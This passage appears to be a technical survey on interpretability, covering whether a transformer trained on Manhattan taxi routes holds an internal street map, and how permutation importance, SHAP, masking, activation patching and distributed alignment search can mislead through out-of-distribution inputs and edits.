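The researchers passed each intersection's average state through the model's output layer and recovered the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the model also represents where each street leads, they trained a linear readout to predict the next intersection from the current state and a turn. It was correct for 89.2% of queries at intersections left out of its training. They also inserted an intersection's direction into a short artificial prompt, followed by a turn, and checked which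 intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

The evidence for streets is therefore good but weaker than the evidence for intersections. The readout shows that the information is available but doesn't show that the model uses it. The artificial prompt test involves an intervention, but it may underestimate what the model has learned, since a smaller model's scores on it fell during training while the readout became more accurate.

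The model keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position instead of working it out from the whole list of turns. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the positions stored at earlier steps of rides with 27 to 34 moves, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the record of the taxi's turns left accuracy at 99.0%.

The model chooses between legal turns using what the researchers call a *goal compass*, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. The researchers could read this direction with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a new direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, also with a median error of 18 degrees. Removing the compass reduced arrivals from 94% to 23% for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. A model can therefore have an accurate map and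 still be bad at reaching destinations.

### How a ride goes off the map

The model stores thousands of intersections as directions in a small part of its internal state. About 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation among 4,516 intersection directions, so many of the directions overlap, an arrangement researchers call *superposition*. The angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees.

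Overlap makes the position estimate vulnerable to noise. Let s be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and θ the angle between its direction and that of another intersection. The true signal also activates the other one, with strength s·cos θ, so the true intersection leads by

s(1 − cos θ).

For θ = 48 degrees, the lead is about a third of s. If s falls from 500 to 250, the lead falls from about 165 to 83, and noise is more likely to make the wrong intersection look stronger. Beckmann and colleagues call such an error a slip.

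Most slips are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions. A turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is therefore usually legal at the true one, and the stored recent positions can correct the estimate within a few moves. Illegal turns become likely when the signal is so weak that noise activates an intersection with different exits. Sometimes the true intersection is still the most active, but others are active enough to make an illegal turn likely.

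The signal is particularly weak when a ride has already lasted a long time and is still far from its destination. Training rides start a median of 9 moves from their destination, but the pairs used for map reconstruction are a median of 32 moves apart. States with at least 60 moves completed and at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the reconstruction test, which Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test. In that test, they account for 57% of the rides that end in an illegal turn.

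Detours push rides into the same conditions. The least likely legal turn almost always leads away from the destination, and by move 60 the median detour ride is still about 30 moves away. States with at least 40 moves completed and at least 20 to go make up 32% of the detour test, 15% of the stress test and 0.4% of ordinary rides. A single forced turn weakens the position signal no more than a turn the model chose. The damage comes from many forced turns together, which also produce routes that were very unlikely in training. Of 10,000 rides with a 75% chance of a detour at each turn, 25.6% ended in an illegal turn, 10.7% stopped in the wrong place and 63.6% arrived.

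This account may also explain why the reconstructed map looked worse than the control, which ruled out random copying errors but not errors of position. If we change one direction in a valid route, the later turns still fit the original streets, so the algorithm can often repair the route with one false street between neighbouring intersections. But if the model's position estimate jumps to another part of the map, the later turns fit the streets there, and the algorithm may have to draw a long false street to reach them.

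### Repairing the position signal

If weak signals and noise cause the illegal turns, correcting them should make the model's turns legal. Beckmann and colleagues edited the states just before illegal turns in the stress test. Removing the noise reduced the probability of an illegal turn by between 63% and 90%, depending on the type of failure. The same kinds of edit also worked in the detour test, where random edits of equal size reduced that probability by at most 9%. The researchers also caused illegal turns by weakening the signal and adding noise in states where the model would otherwise have chosen a legal turn.

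They then strengthened the correct position after every move of complete rides.

| | Original model | With the correct position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful detour rides | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Strengthening the signal prevented about two thirds of the illegal-turn failures in the stress test, but only about a quarter of the failures in the detour test. Some of the remaining failures are probably rides that stopped in the wrong place, and the stronger signal does not remove the noise. The account could also be missing another cause, and editing a model's internal state can itself create unfamiliar states. Because the repair relied on a separate program that tracked the taxi's location, it helps diagnose the failure but doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself.

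It is also unclear why the signal weakens so much. When the researchers changed only the destination, replacing it with a more distant one, the signal weakened in 86.5% of cases, but they do not know what purpose this adjustment serves. They suggest training on more rides that are both long and far from their destination, which should reduce the failures if their account is right, but they did not test this.

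### What failure under detours implies about the map

The detour test is direct evidence that this model would too often give impossible directions to someone who needed a route around roadworks, whatever is inside it. But an illegal turn could result from a missing street in the model's map, an error about the taxi's position or a failure to use that information correctly, and the test alone can't distinguish these causes. Qian and colleagues found a similar problem with brain circuits, where different mechanisms produced the same recorded activity.

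The compression test is just as hard to interpret. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and in every pair the model had correctly located the taxi at the shared intersection. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. In another experiment, when they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still had the correct position at the start of nearly every continuation.

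Part of the disagreement is about what it means to recover a map. Vafa and colleagues define it by the model's output, which must accept every legal continuation of any valid route and no others. The random-walk model still fails by that definition. They also interpret the failure more strongly, as evidence that the model's underlying map is incoherent. That doesn't follow from the failure, and the internal evidence counts against it.

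Other models trained on the same random walks support the distinction between having a map and using it reliably. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained narrower networks for six passes through the data instead of one. When each turn had a 75% chance of a random detour, 85% of an ordinary network's routes were valid, compared with 95% for a network that also learned to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next turn. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original 74%, because Teoh and colleagues used only destinations up to 50 moves away, so as not to mistake failures of long-range planning for errors in the map.

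On the harsher detour test, Beckmann and colleagues measured success rates of 77.5% and 78.5% for these two networks, compared with 63.1% for the original model. The networks' internal maps were about as accurate as the original's, but they made fewer slips in the stress test, where the wrong intersection was strongest in 0.6% and 0.2% of steps, compared with 1.5% for the original. The longer training may explain some of this improvement.

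### Models trained on shortest routes

Beckmann and colleagues also applied their tests to the two models trained on shortest routes, and there the original conclusion holds up much better.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest with random delays | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
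| Next intersections predicted by the readout | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose exact legal turns were recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Successful detour rides | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

These models have a working sense of direction but show little sign of an accurate street map. That is enough for the routes they trained on, and it is consistent with the sharp drop in their performance after small detours.

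Low scores on internal tests don't prove that a map is absent either, because the scores depend on the method used. In a separate test of the shortest-route model, a trained readout identified the taxi's position 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the method based on average states. But editing the position worked less often with the readout's directions (20.5% of cases) than with those from the average states (35.5%). The model contains more information about position than the table suggests, but there is little evidence that it uses this information as a map.

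A smaller experiment found a similar difference. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on four-by-four grids with new place names in every example. One model predicted the next step of random walks, and others planned shortest routes after reading a walk through the grid. From the eighth of 12 layers onwards, the random-walk model could complete a loop even after the researchers erased the stored directions of earlier moves, so it had already combined them into a position. The planning models relied on those directions throughout. One of them was perfect on its usual task but found only 3.6% of the routes between opposite edges of a five-by-five grid. The models differed in both task and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random walks.

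The reply does not address the original study's evidence from outside Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues also tested a model trained on championship games of Othello. When they replaced 1% of its moves with random legal ones, only 66% of its games remained valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 5% of its games did. A model trained on artificially generated games kept at least 97% of its games valid even when they replaced half the moves. Beckmann and colleagues did not examine either model, so it remains unknown whether the championship model lacks a representation of the board or has one and fails to use it.

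Three of the original study's five authors and a new colleague later proposed another way to look for a map. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they repeatedly fit a model to small artificial datasets that follow the rules of a known world, then check whether its predictions for new cases follow those rules too. This tests whether a model's knowledge carries over to new tasks, not whether it can follow a detour or whether its internal states contain a map.

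## Explaining a model by altering its inputs

Like the detour test, many popular methods for explaining predictions involve changing part of a model's input and recording how the output responds. Such a method might show how heavily a bank's model relies on an applicant's income. But the altered inputs are often unlike any in the training data, so the result may depend on how the model happens to extrapolate.

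*Permutation importance*, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one feature. The analyst shuffles only that feature's values among the rows of a dataset and runs the model again without retraining it. The importance is the rise in the average error. A *partial dependence plot* shows how the model's average prediction changes with a feature's value. The analyst sets the feature to one value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values.

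SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, explains how much each feature moved a single prediction away from the model's average prediction. It divides this difference among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. SHAP reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the model's expected output, given the features known so far. A feature's SHAP value is its average credit over all possible orders. The model needs a value for every input, so the software fills in the unknown features, usually with values from other rows of the dataset. For text, researchers delete words or replace them with a placeholder called a mask token, and record how much the model's confidence falls.

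All these methods can create inputs that never occur. Shuffling a feature breaks its link with the outcome, as intended, but also its links with the other features. If a dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features*.

### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose that two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the outcome is their sum. The models x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ then make the same correct prediction for every example. Shuffling x₁ replaces it with x₁′, an independent draw from the same distribution. If the coefficient of x₁ is β, the prediction changes by β(x₁′ − x₁), and the average squared error rises by

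β² × E[(x₁′ − x₁)²] = 2β² × Var(x₁) = 2β².

The same formula applies to x₂. In the first model, shuffling either feature raises the squared error by 2. In the second, shuffling x₁ raises it by 8 and shuffling x₂ has no effect.

Any model of the form (1 + c)x₁ + (1 − c)x₂ makes the same predictions on the data, but the importances of x₁ and x₂ are 2(1 + c)² and 2(1 − c)². With c = 10 they are 242 and 162. The data don't limit c, so any limit comes from the model's architecture and training. If we shuffle the two columns together, so that each pair stays equal, the error rises by 8 for every value of c.

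Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for SHAP in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. In their example, all the data lie on the diagonal of a square, and the model is constant within each cell of a grid. Changing the model's output in cells that contain no data can change the SHAP values without changing any prediction on the data. Within this class of models, a SHAP explanation therefore doesn't narrow down what the model predicts for real cases.

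### What correlated features do to importance scores

Real features are rarely identical, but strong correlation has a similar effect. Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this in simulations and later published an expanded version with Siyu Zhou as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021). They generated ten features between 0 and 1 and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had weight 1, the sixth had weight 0, and the last four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on datasets of 2,000 rows each.

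When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and networks ranked them above the other features with weight 1, and often above the feature with weight 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for the linear models, which extrapolated correctly because the true function was linear. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

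A smaller simulation showed how a random forest can make an irrelevant feature seem important. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect but was strongly correlated with x₁. Each decision tree in the forest divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts the average training outcome in each rectangle. Almost no examples had a high x₁ and a low x₂, so a rectangle covering that corner also had to include examples from elsewhere. In some trees, these were examples in which both features were high, and in others, examples in which both were low. Shuffling x₂ moved many rows into such corners and changed their predictions, so x₂ appeared to matter. With neural networks, the problem was instead that networks trained on data from the same source disagreed more and more as the inputs moved away from the data.

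The simplest way to avoid these inputs is to drop or shuffle the feature and then train a new model. Hooker and Mentch compared ordinary permutation importance with retraining, using random forests and a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature appeared important under the ordinary method but ranked quite low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. Someone using the ordinary scores to select features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed the analysis. Retraining takes more computation, and it measures something different, because the new model can rely on one of two correlated features when the other is missing. Both features then get low scores.

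### Removing words from a text

A text with most of its words masked is also out of distribution for an ordinary language classifier. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examine the consequences in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by masking the word. Each explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask token. Because the mask token never appeared in the sentiment data, the model's output for it depends largely on the network's initial weights and training settings.

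Critics of masking had usually objected that nobody can tell whether a model's performance fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for a particular trained model, because changing the words changed the output. Their own objection is to what readers will conclude, since people expect an explanation to show what the model has learned to treat as evidence and don't expect it to depend on a random seed.

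The proposed remedy, Counterfactual Training, trains the model on masked inputs as well as complete ones. For each training example, it adds a copy that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random, with the original label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. On texts with words removed, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than with standard training.

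Retraining also changed how good the explanations looked. One common test keeps only the words that an explanation marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence falls. A smaller fall counts as a better result. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the best search method found words that left the standard models 1.7 points more confident than the complete text did. For the retrained models, the best selections lowered confidence by 14.2 points. Hase and colleagues explain that fragments that push a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the model is unfamiliar with fragments.

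Counterfactual Training produces a new model, so it can't explain one that is already in use. For ordinary models, Hase and colleagues recommend replacing the removed words with the mask token or making the network ignore them. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model sounds more realistic, but it often reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did, possibly because plausible new words can introduce misleading evidence.

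### Restricted permutations

For data in tables, another solution is to keep the model and make the altered inputs more realistic. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*:

1. Convert each feature to a normal scale by rank, so that its median becomes 0 and its values follow a bell curve.
2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others on this scale.
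3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results to the feature's original scale.

Each new value stays within the feature's observed range and roughly preserves its relation to the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the original data if correlations on the normal scale capture all the dependence between features. Real data may not satisfy this condition.

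Restricted shuffling was tested on 506 Boston house prices, with a mean of about 22.5 thousand dollars and a variance of about 84. A linear regression with interactions between pairs of features predicted held-out prices well (R² = 0.92). Ordinary shuffling of one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. Always predicting the average price would give an error of only about 84, so the predictions on the shuffled inputs were absurd. With restricted shuffling, the importance of this feature fell to 0.72, and that of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65. Property tax and access to highways became the most important features.

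SHAP had the same problem with this regression. For a house worth $8,800, which the model valued at $6,000, the SHAP value for property tax was $448,000. One of the predictions used to calculate that value was a price of about -$1 million.

The size of the problem depends on the model. Ordinary shuffling distorted a random forest's scores much less, probably because a forest averages prices from its training data and so cannot predict a price outside their range. The choice of restriction also matters. A second method from Borgonovo and colleagues, which uses artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, reduced the zoning feature's importance in the regression only to 54.

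Borgonovo and colleagues also repeated the ten-feature simulation. By their definition, the correct importance of each of the first two features is 0.17 when the two are independent and 0.03 when their correlation is 0.9. Restricted shuffling came close to these values for linear models and neural networks, but varied more for random forests. Hooker and Mentch had judged the rankings in the same simulation by the features' weights, which don't change with the correlation. A score of 0.03 is correct if importance means what a feature adds beyond the others, but much too low if it means how strongly the function responds to it.

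### Describing the function or respecting the data

The same disagreement arises for SHAP, where it concerns how to fill in the unknown features. *Marginal* SHAP, also called interventional, draws them from their usual distribution, whatever the known features are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

*Conditional* SHAP, also called observational, draws them only from cases that match the known features:

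v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S].

The table applies both versions to the equal-features example, for a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1. Each cell gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ in that order.

| | Model x₁ + x₂ | Model 2x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation importance | 2 and 2 | 8 and 0 |
| Permutation that preserves x₁ = x₂ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Marginal SHAP | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

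The marginal methods give different explanations for two models that make the same predictions on real data. Each conditional method gives both models the same explanation, but conditional SHAP assigns half the credit to a feature the second model doesn't use, and conditional permutation makes both features look useless.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal explanations in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into a program. In the world, age may affect income, but typing a different age into the program doesn't change the income entered beside it. The program's output under do(X_S = x_S) is therefore the marginal average, and we can calculate it without knowing how the real features affect each other. In their view, improving SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake, because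 an explanation of a program shouldn't credit an input that the program ignores.

The main argument on the other side is that a model's output for impossible inputs is irrelevant to its use and can overwhelm everything else, as in the Boston regression. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes this position to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management. Conditional explanations also have a practical drawback, because analysts usually don't know the conditional distribution and have to estimate it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries large pretrained models for this.

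Zhu and Apley (2025) quantify the distortions of conditional methods in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. Take a linear model whose features have variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between x₁ and x₂. A standard conditional measure of the importance of x₁ is β²(1 − ρ²), which is only 2% of β² when ρ = 0.99. If the model ignores x₂, the average squared conditional SHAP values are

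(1 − ¾ρ²)β² for x₁ and ¼ρ²β² for x₂.

As ρ approaches 1, both approach ¼β², so the ignored feature looks as important as the one the model uses.

Zhu and Apley consider this as serious as extrapolation, and propose a method that moves each feature only a short distance from its real value and adds up the changes in the prediction. For a linear model with these features, each feature's importance is β² regardless of the correlation, and features the model ignores score zero. The method avoids inputs far from the real ones but does not fully resolve the equal-features example. In that example, even a small change to x₁ alone produces an input outside the support of the data, and the scores would be 1 and 1 for the first model and 4 and 0 for the second.

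Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then used each method to choose which of an applicant's features to reset to the average. Resetting the features chosen by marginal SHAP lowered the predicted risk much faster, because conditional SHAP can credit features that the model ignores, and resetting those does nothing. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the model had left out.

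The gene result supports conditional SHAP less strongly than it first appears to, because Chen and colleagues found that marginal SHAP did about as well with a model that shares weight among correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Conditional explanations can also help detect hidden bias. Chen and colleagues found that conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index in a model that predicts death within five years from four features, even though body mass index was not an input. The same calculation could reveal that a model's predictions track a sensitive characteristic that its developers deliberately excluded, although it would not show that the model uses that characteristic directly.

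Marginal explanations have a clear advantage when distribution shift is a concern. If x₁ and x₂ stop being equal after deployment, the models x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ will make different predictions, and only a marginal explanation reveals this in advance. But both models fit the training data equally well, so another training run on the same data might produce a model with a different explanation. Shuffling also weights impossible combinations by how often they arise by chance, which may not resemble the shift that occurs.

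The most widely used SHAP software takes the marginal approach, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). *xplainfi* (2026) describes an intermediate option, relative feature importance, which preserves a feature's relation to some chosen features and breaks its relation to the rest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values name the version they used.

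It is less clear that the choice affects people's decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values by having 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, review 3,735 cases. No version made participants' decisions more accurate than they were with no explanation, but the explanations consistently made participants more confident.

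### Importance is not advice about the world

Even an accurate description of a model can mislead someone who wants to change the outcome it predicts. Scott Lundberg, a developer of SHAP, and four colleagues at Microsoft illustrate this with simulated data in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. In their example, a company trains a model to predict which customers will renew a subscription, then uses SHAP to examine it. Because the data are simulated, the researchers know the true effect of changing each feature.

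| Feature | Pattern in the model's predictions | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase |
| Advertising spending | More spending, more renewals | None |
| State of the economy | Better economy, more renewals | Increase |

Customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter more bugs, and they are also more likely to report them and to renew. Encountering bugs makes renewal less likely. The sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested. Need for the product therefore confounds the effects of both bugs and discounts on renewal, and the company has no record of it. The state of the economy is unrelated to the other features and to any hidden confounder, so SHAP estimates its effect correctly. The model can properly use all of these patterns for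 prediction.

Advertising is a different case, because the company has recorded the confounders. It advertises more to customers who use the product heavily or have recently upgraded, and both groups tend to renew. Because training favors simple rules, the model uses advertising as a proxy for both heavy use and recent upgrades. To find the effect of advertising itself, Dillon and colleagues use *double machine learning*. They train two models on the other features, one to predict advertising and one to predict renewal, then test whether the models' errors are related. They find no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

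The same method fails for discounts. It estimates a large negative effect because it can't adjust for need, which nobody measured. To find out whether discounts work, the company would have to offer them at random or find a source of variation in discounts that is unrelated to need, such as a fixed revenue threshold for eligibility.

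## Explaining a model by altering its internal activations

Altering a model's input shows what its output depends on, but not how the model computes it. To study the computation, researchers edit the model's *activations*, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. An edited activation can be out of distribution for the layers that process it next, just as a shuffled record can be for a whole model.

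### Patching, steering and alignment search

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We store one component's activation during that run, then insert it while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably carries information about the landmark.

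In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) apply the method to a network that classifies sounds. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one module in its first block with the output from a run on a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed. Replacing the same module's output in the second or third block also changed the prediction. They conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for the vacuum cleaner prediction.

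*Steering* adds a vector to an activation. Researchers usually calculate the vector as the average activation on examples with some property minus the average on examples without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a steering vector for refusal, which strongly affects whether models refuse requests. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), steering can test whether a feature causes a behaviour, because if it does, changing the feature should change the behaviour predictably. The review also calls steering fragile, because its effects depend heavily on the layer, strength, prompts and model.

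A concept may correspond to a direction across many units instead of to any single unit. A direction is a vector v of length one, and an activation's position p along it is a weighted sum of the units. To patch only this direction from run A into run B, we set

new activation = (activation in B) + (p_A − p_B)v.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction v whose patch most reliably gives the answer B would have if the concept had its value from A. The share of new patches that give the expected answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Researchers take a high accuracy as evidence that the model represents the concept along v. But the search optimises only for the answer, so it can find a direction that gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

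### Combinations that never occur naturally

All these techniques assume that the edited state is one that the model could reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching can violate this assumption even in a very simple case. Suppose that the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r, centred on zero. One run gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. If we take the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, we get (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

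√(r² + r²) = √2 × r, or about 1.41r.

Altering some coordinates of an activation can produce a combination of values that never occurs naturally, even if each value does. Among convex sets of natural activations, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem, because every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far edited activations are from natural ones in language models. They tested steering with the difference between two average activations, a version of DAS that also learns how much of the activation to edit, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of features. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match another set. For every method, edited activations were further from natural ones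 than natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. Some other researchers have made stronger edits than the ones tested here, multiplying a feature by up to 15.

Some changes to an activation are harmless because the next layer cancels them. If that layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, then any change v with Wv = 0 leaves the result the same, since W(h + v) = Wh. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two units, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 has no effect. An edit can also be harmless if later layers depend only on whether a quantity is positive and the edit doesn't change that quantity's sign.

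Whether a difference matters depends on the claim. In the example with the sum, the edit would not affect a conclusion about the layer's output, but it would mislead someone studying what each unit contributes to that output.

### The right answer through the wrong unit

Grant and colleagues call a difference *pernicious* if it undermines the claim that the experiment is meant to support. The main danger is a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active after an edit. They illustrate this with a small network. It has four inputs, a₁ to a₄, and three hidden units:

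unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a₁ + 0.25a₂ + 0.5a₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(a₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

The network predicts class A if its score, the sum of the three units, is positive. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the researchers add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
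| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network predicts A for both edited states, but in the first, the entire score comes from unit 3, which is zero for every natural state. Someone who looked only at the prediction would wrongly conclude that the first edit had activated the network's usual way of recognising A.

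A hidden pathway can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra context value. The first edited state still gives A when the context value is 0.5, but gives C when it is 0.9. Without the edit, no value below 1 gives C. To rule out such errors, a researcher would have to test the edit in every possible context, which is not feasible.

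### Training edits to stay close to natural states

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS, the *counterfactual latent loss*. For each patch, they find natural inputs for which the variables have the values that the patch should produce, and average the activations to get a target t. The penalty for an edited activation ĥ is

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½cos(ĥ, t),

where the cosine similarity, cos, is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. A weight sets the importance of this penalty relative to the usual aim of producing the right answer.

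In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small penalty weights brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, the researchers replaced the usual objective with the penalty, applied only to the directions that affect the answer. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the accuracy stayed above 99%.

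They also tested whether the directions found this way work for unfamiliar classes. They trained on four closely spaced classes and tested on four widely spaced ones, then did the reverse. Training with the penalty gave better accuracy than training with the usual objective. Across 30 training runs, the distance between edited and natural activations explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar classes.

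The penalty doesn't distinguish harmless differences from pernicious ones. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways. The target can also be unnatural because it is an average. In the four-input network, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which never occurs and has a score of 0, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

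### A direction that only seems to carry information

Makelov and colleagues had already described a hidden pathway that DAS can find. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second would affect it but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

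Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit gives the same output, although the third unit hasn't changed here. Patching either of the first two units alone would not change the output, but patching along a direction that combines them does, because the first unit differs between the runs and the second affects the output.

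Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go to a shop and John then gives something to someone. The correct next word is the name that has appeared only once, here "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use this signal to select the other name. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, a running total to which each layer adds its output.

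Layer 8 also contains a feed-forward module, which contributes almost nothing to the task. It has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. Many directions could therefore act like the first unit in the small network. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for name position in this module and another in the residual stream. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in logits. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

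| Part patched | Reduction in preference | Patches after which the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward module | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the module | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that has no effect on the module's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

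Replacing the whole module's activation with a natural one from the other sentence slightly strengthened the correct preference, but replacing it only along a single direction removed almost half of that preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the single-direction patch created a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They consider the direction in the residual stream genuine, and support this with further tests of the mechanism.

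Researchers can make a language model give a new answer, such as a different city for a landmark, with a small change to the weights of one layer. Others had found that this works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, and the illusion may also explain why. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such a weight change, so the edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

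### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which members of their group developed. They repeated Makelov et al.'s experiment and got very similar results, with an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward module. They interpret 4% as a failure to find anything, since they often see much higher values, including around 85% in an earlier study.

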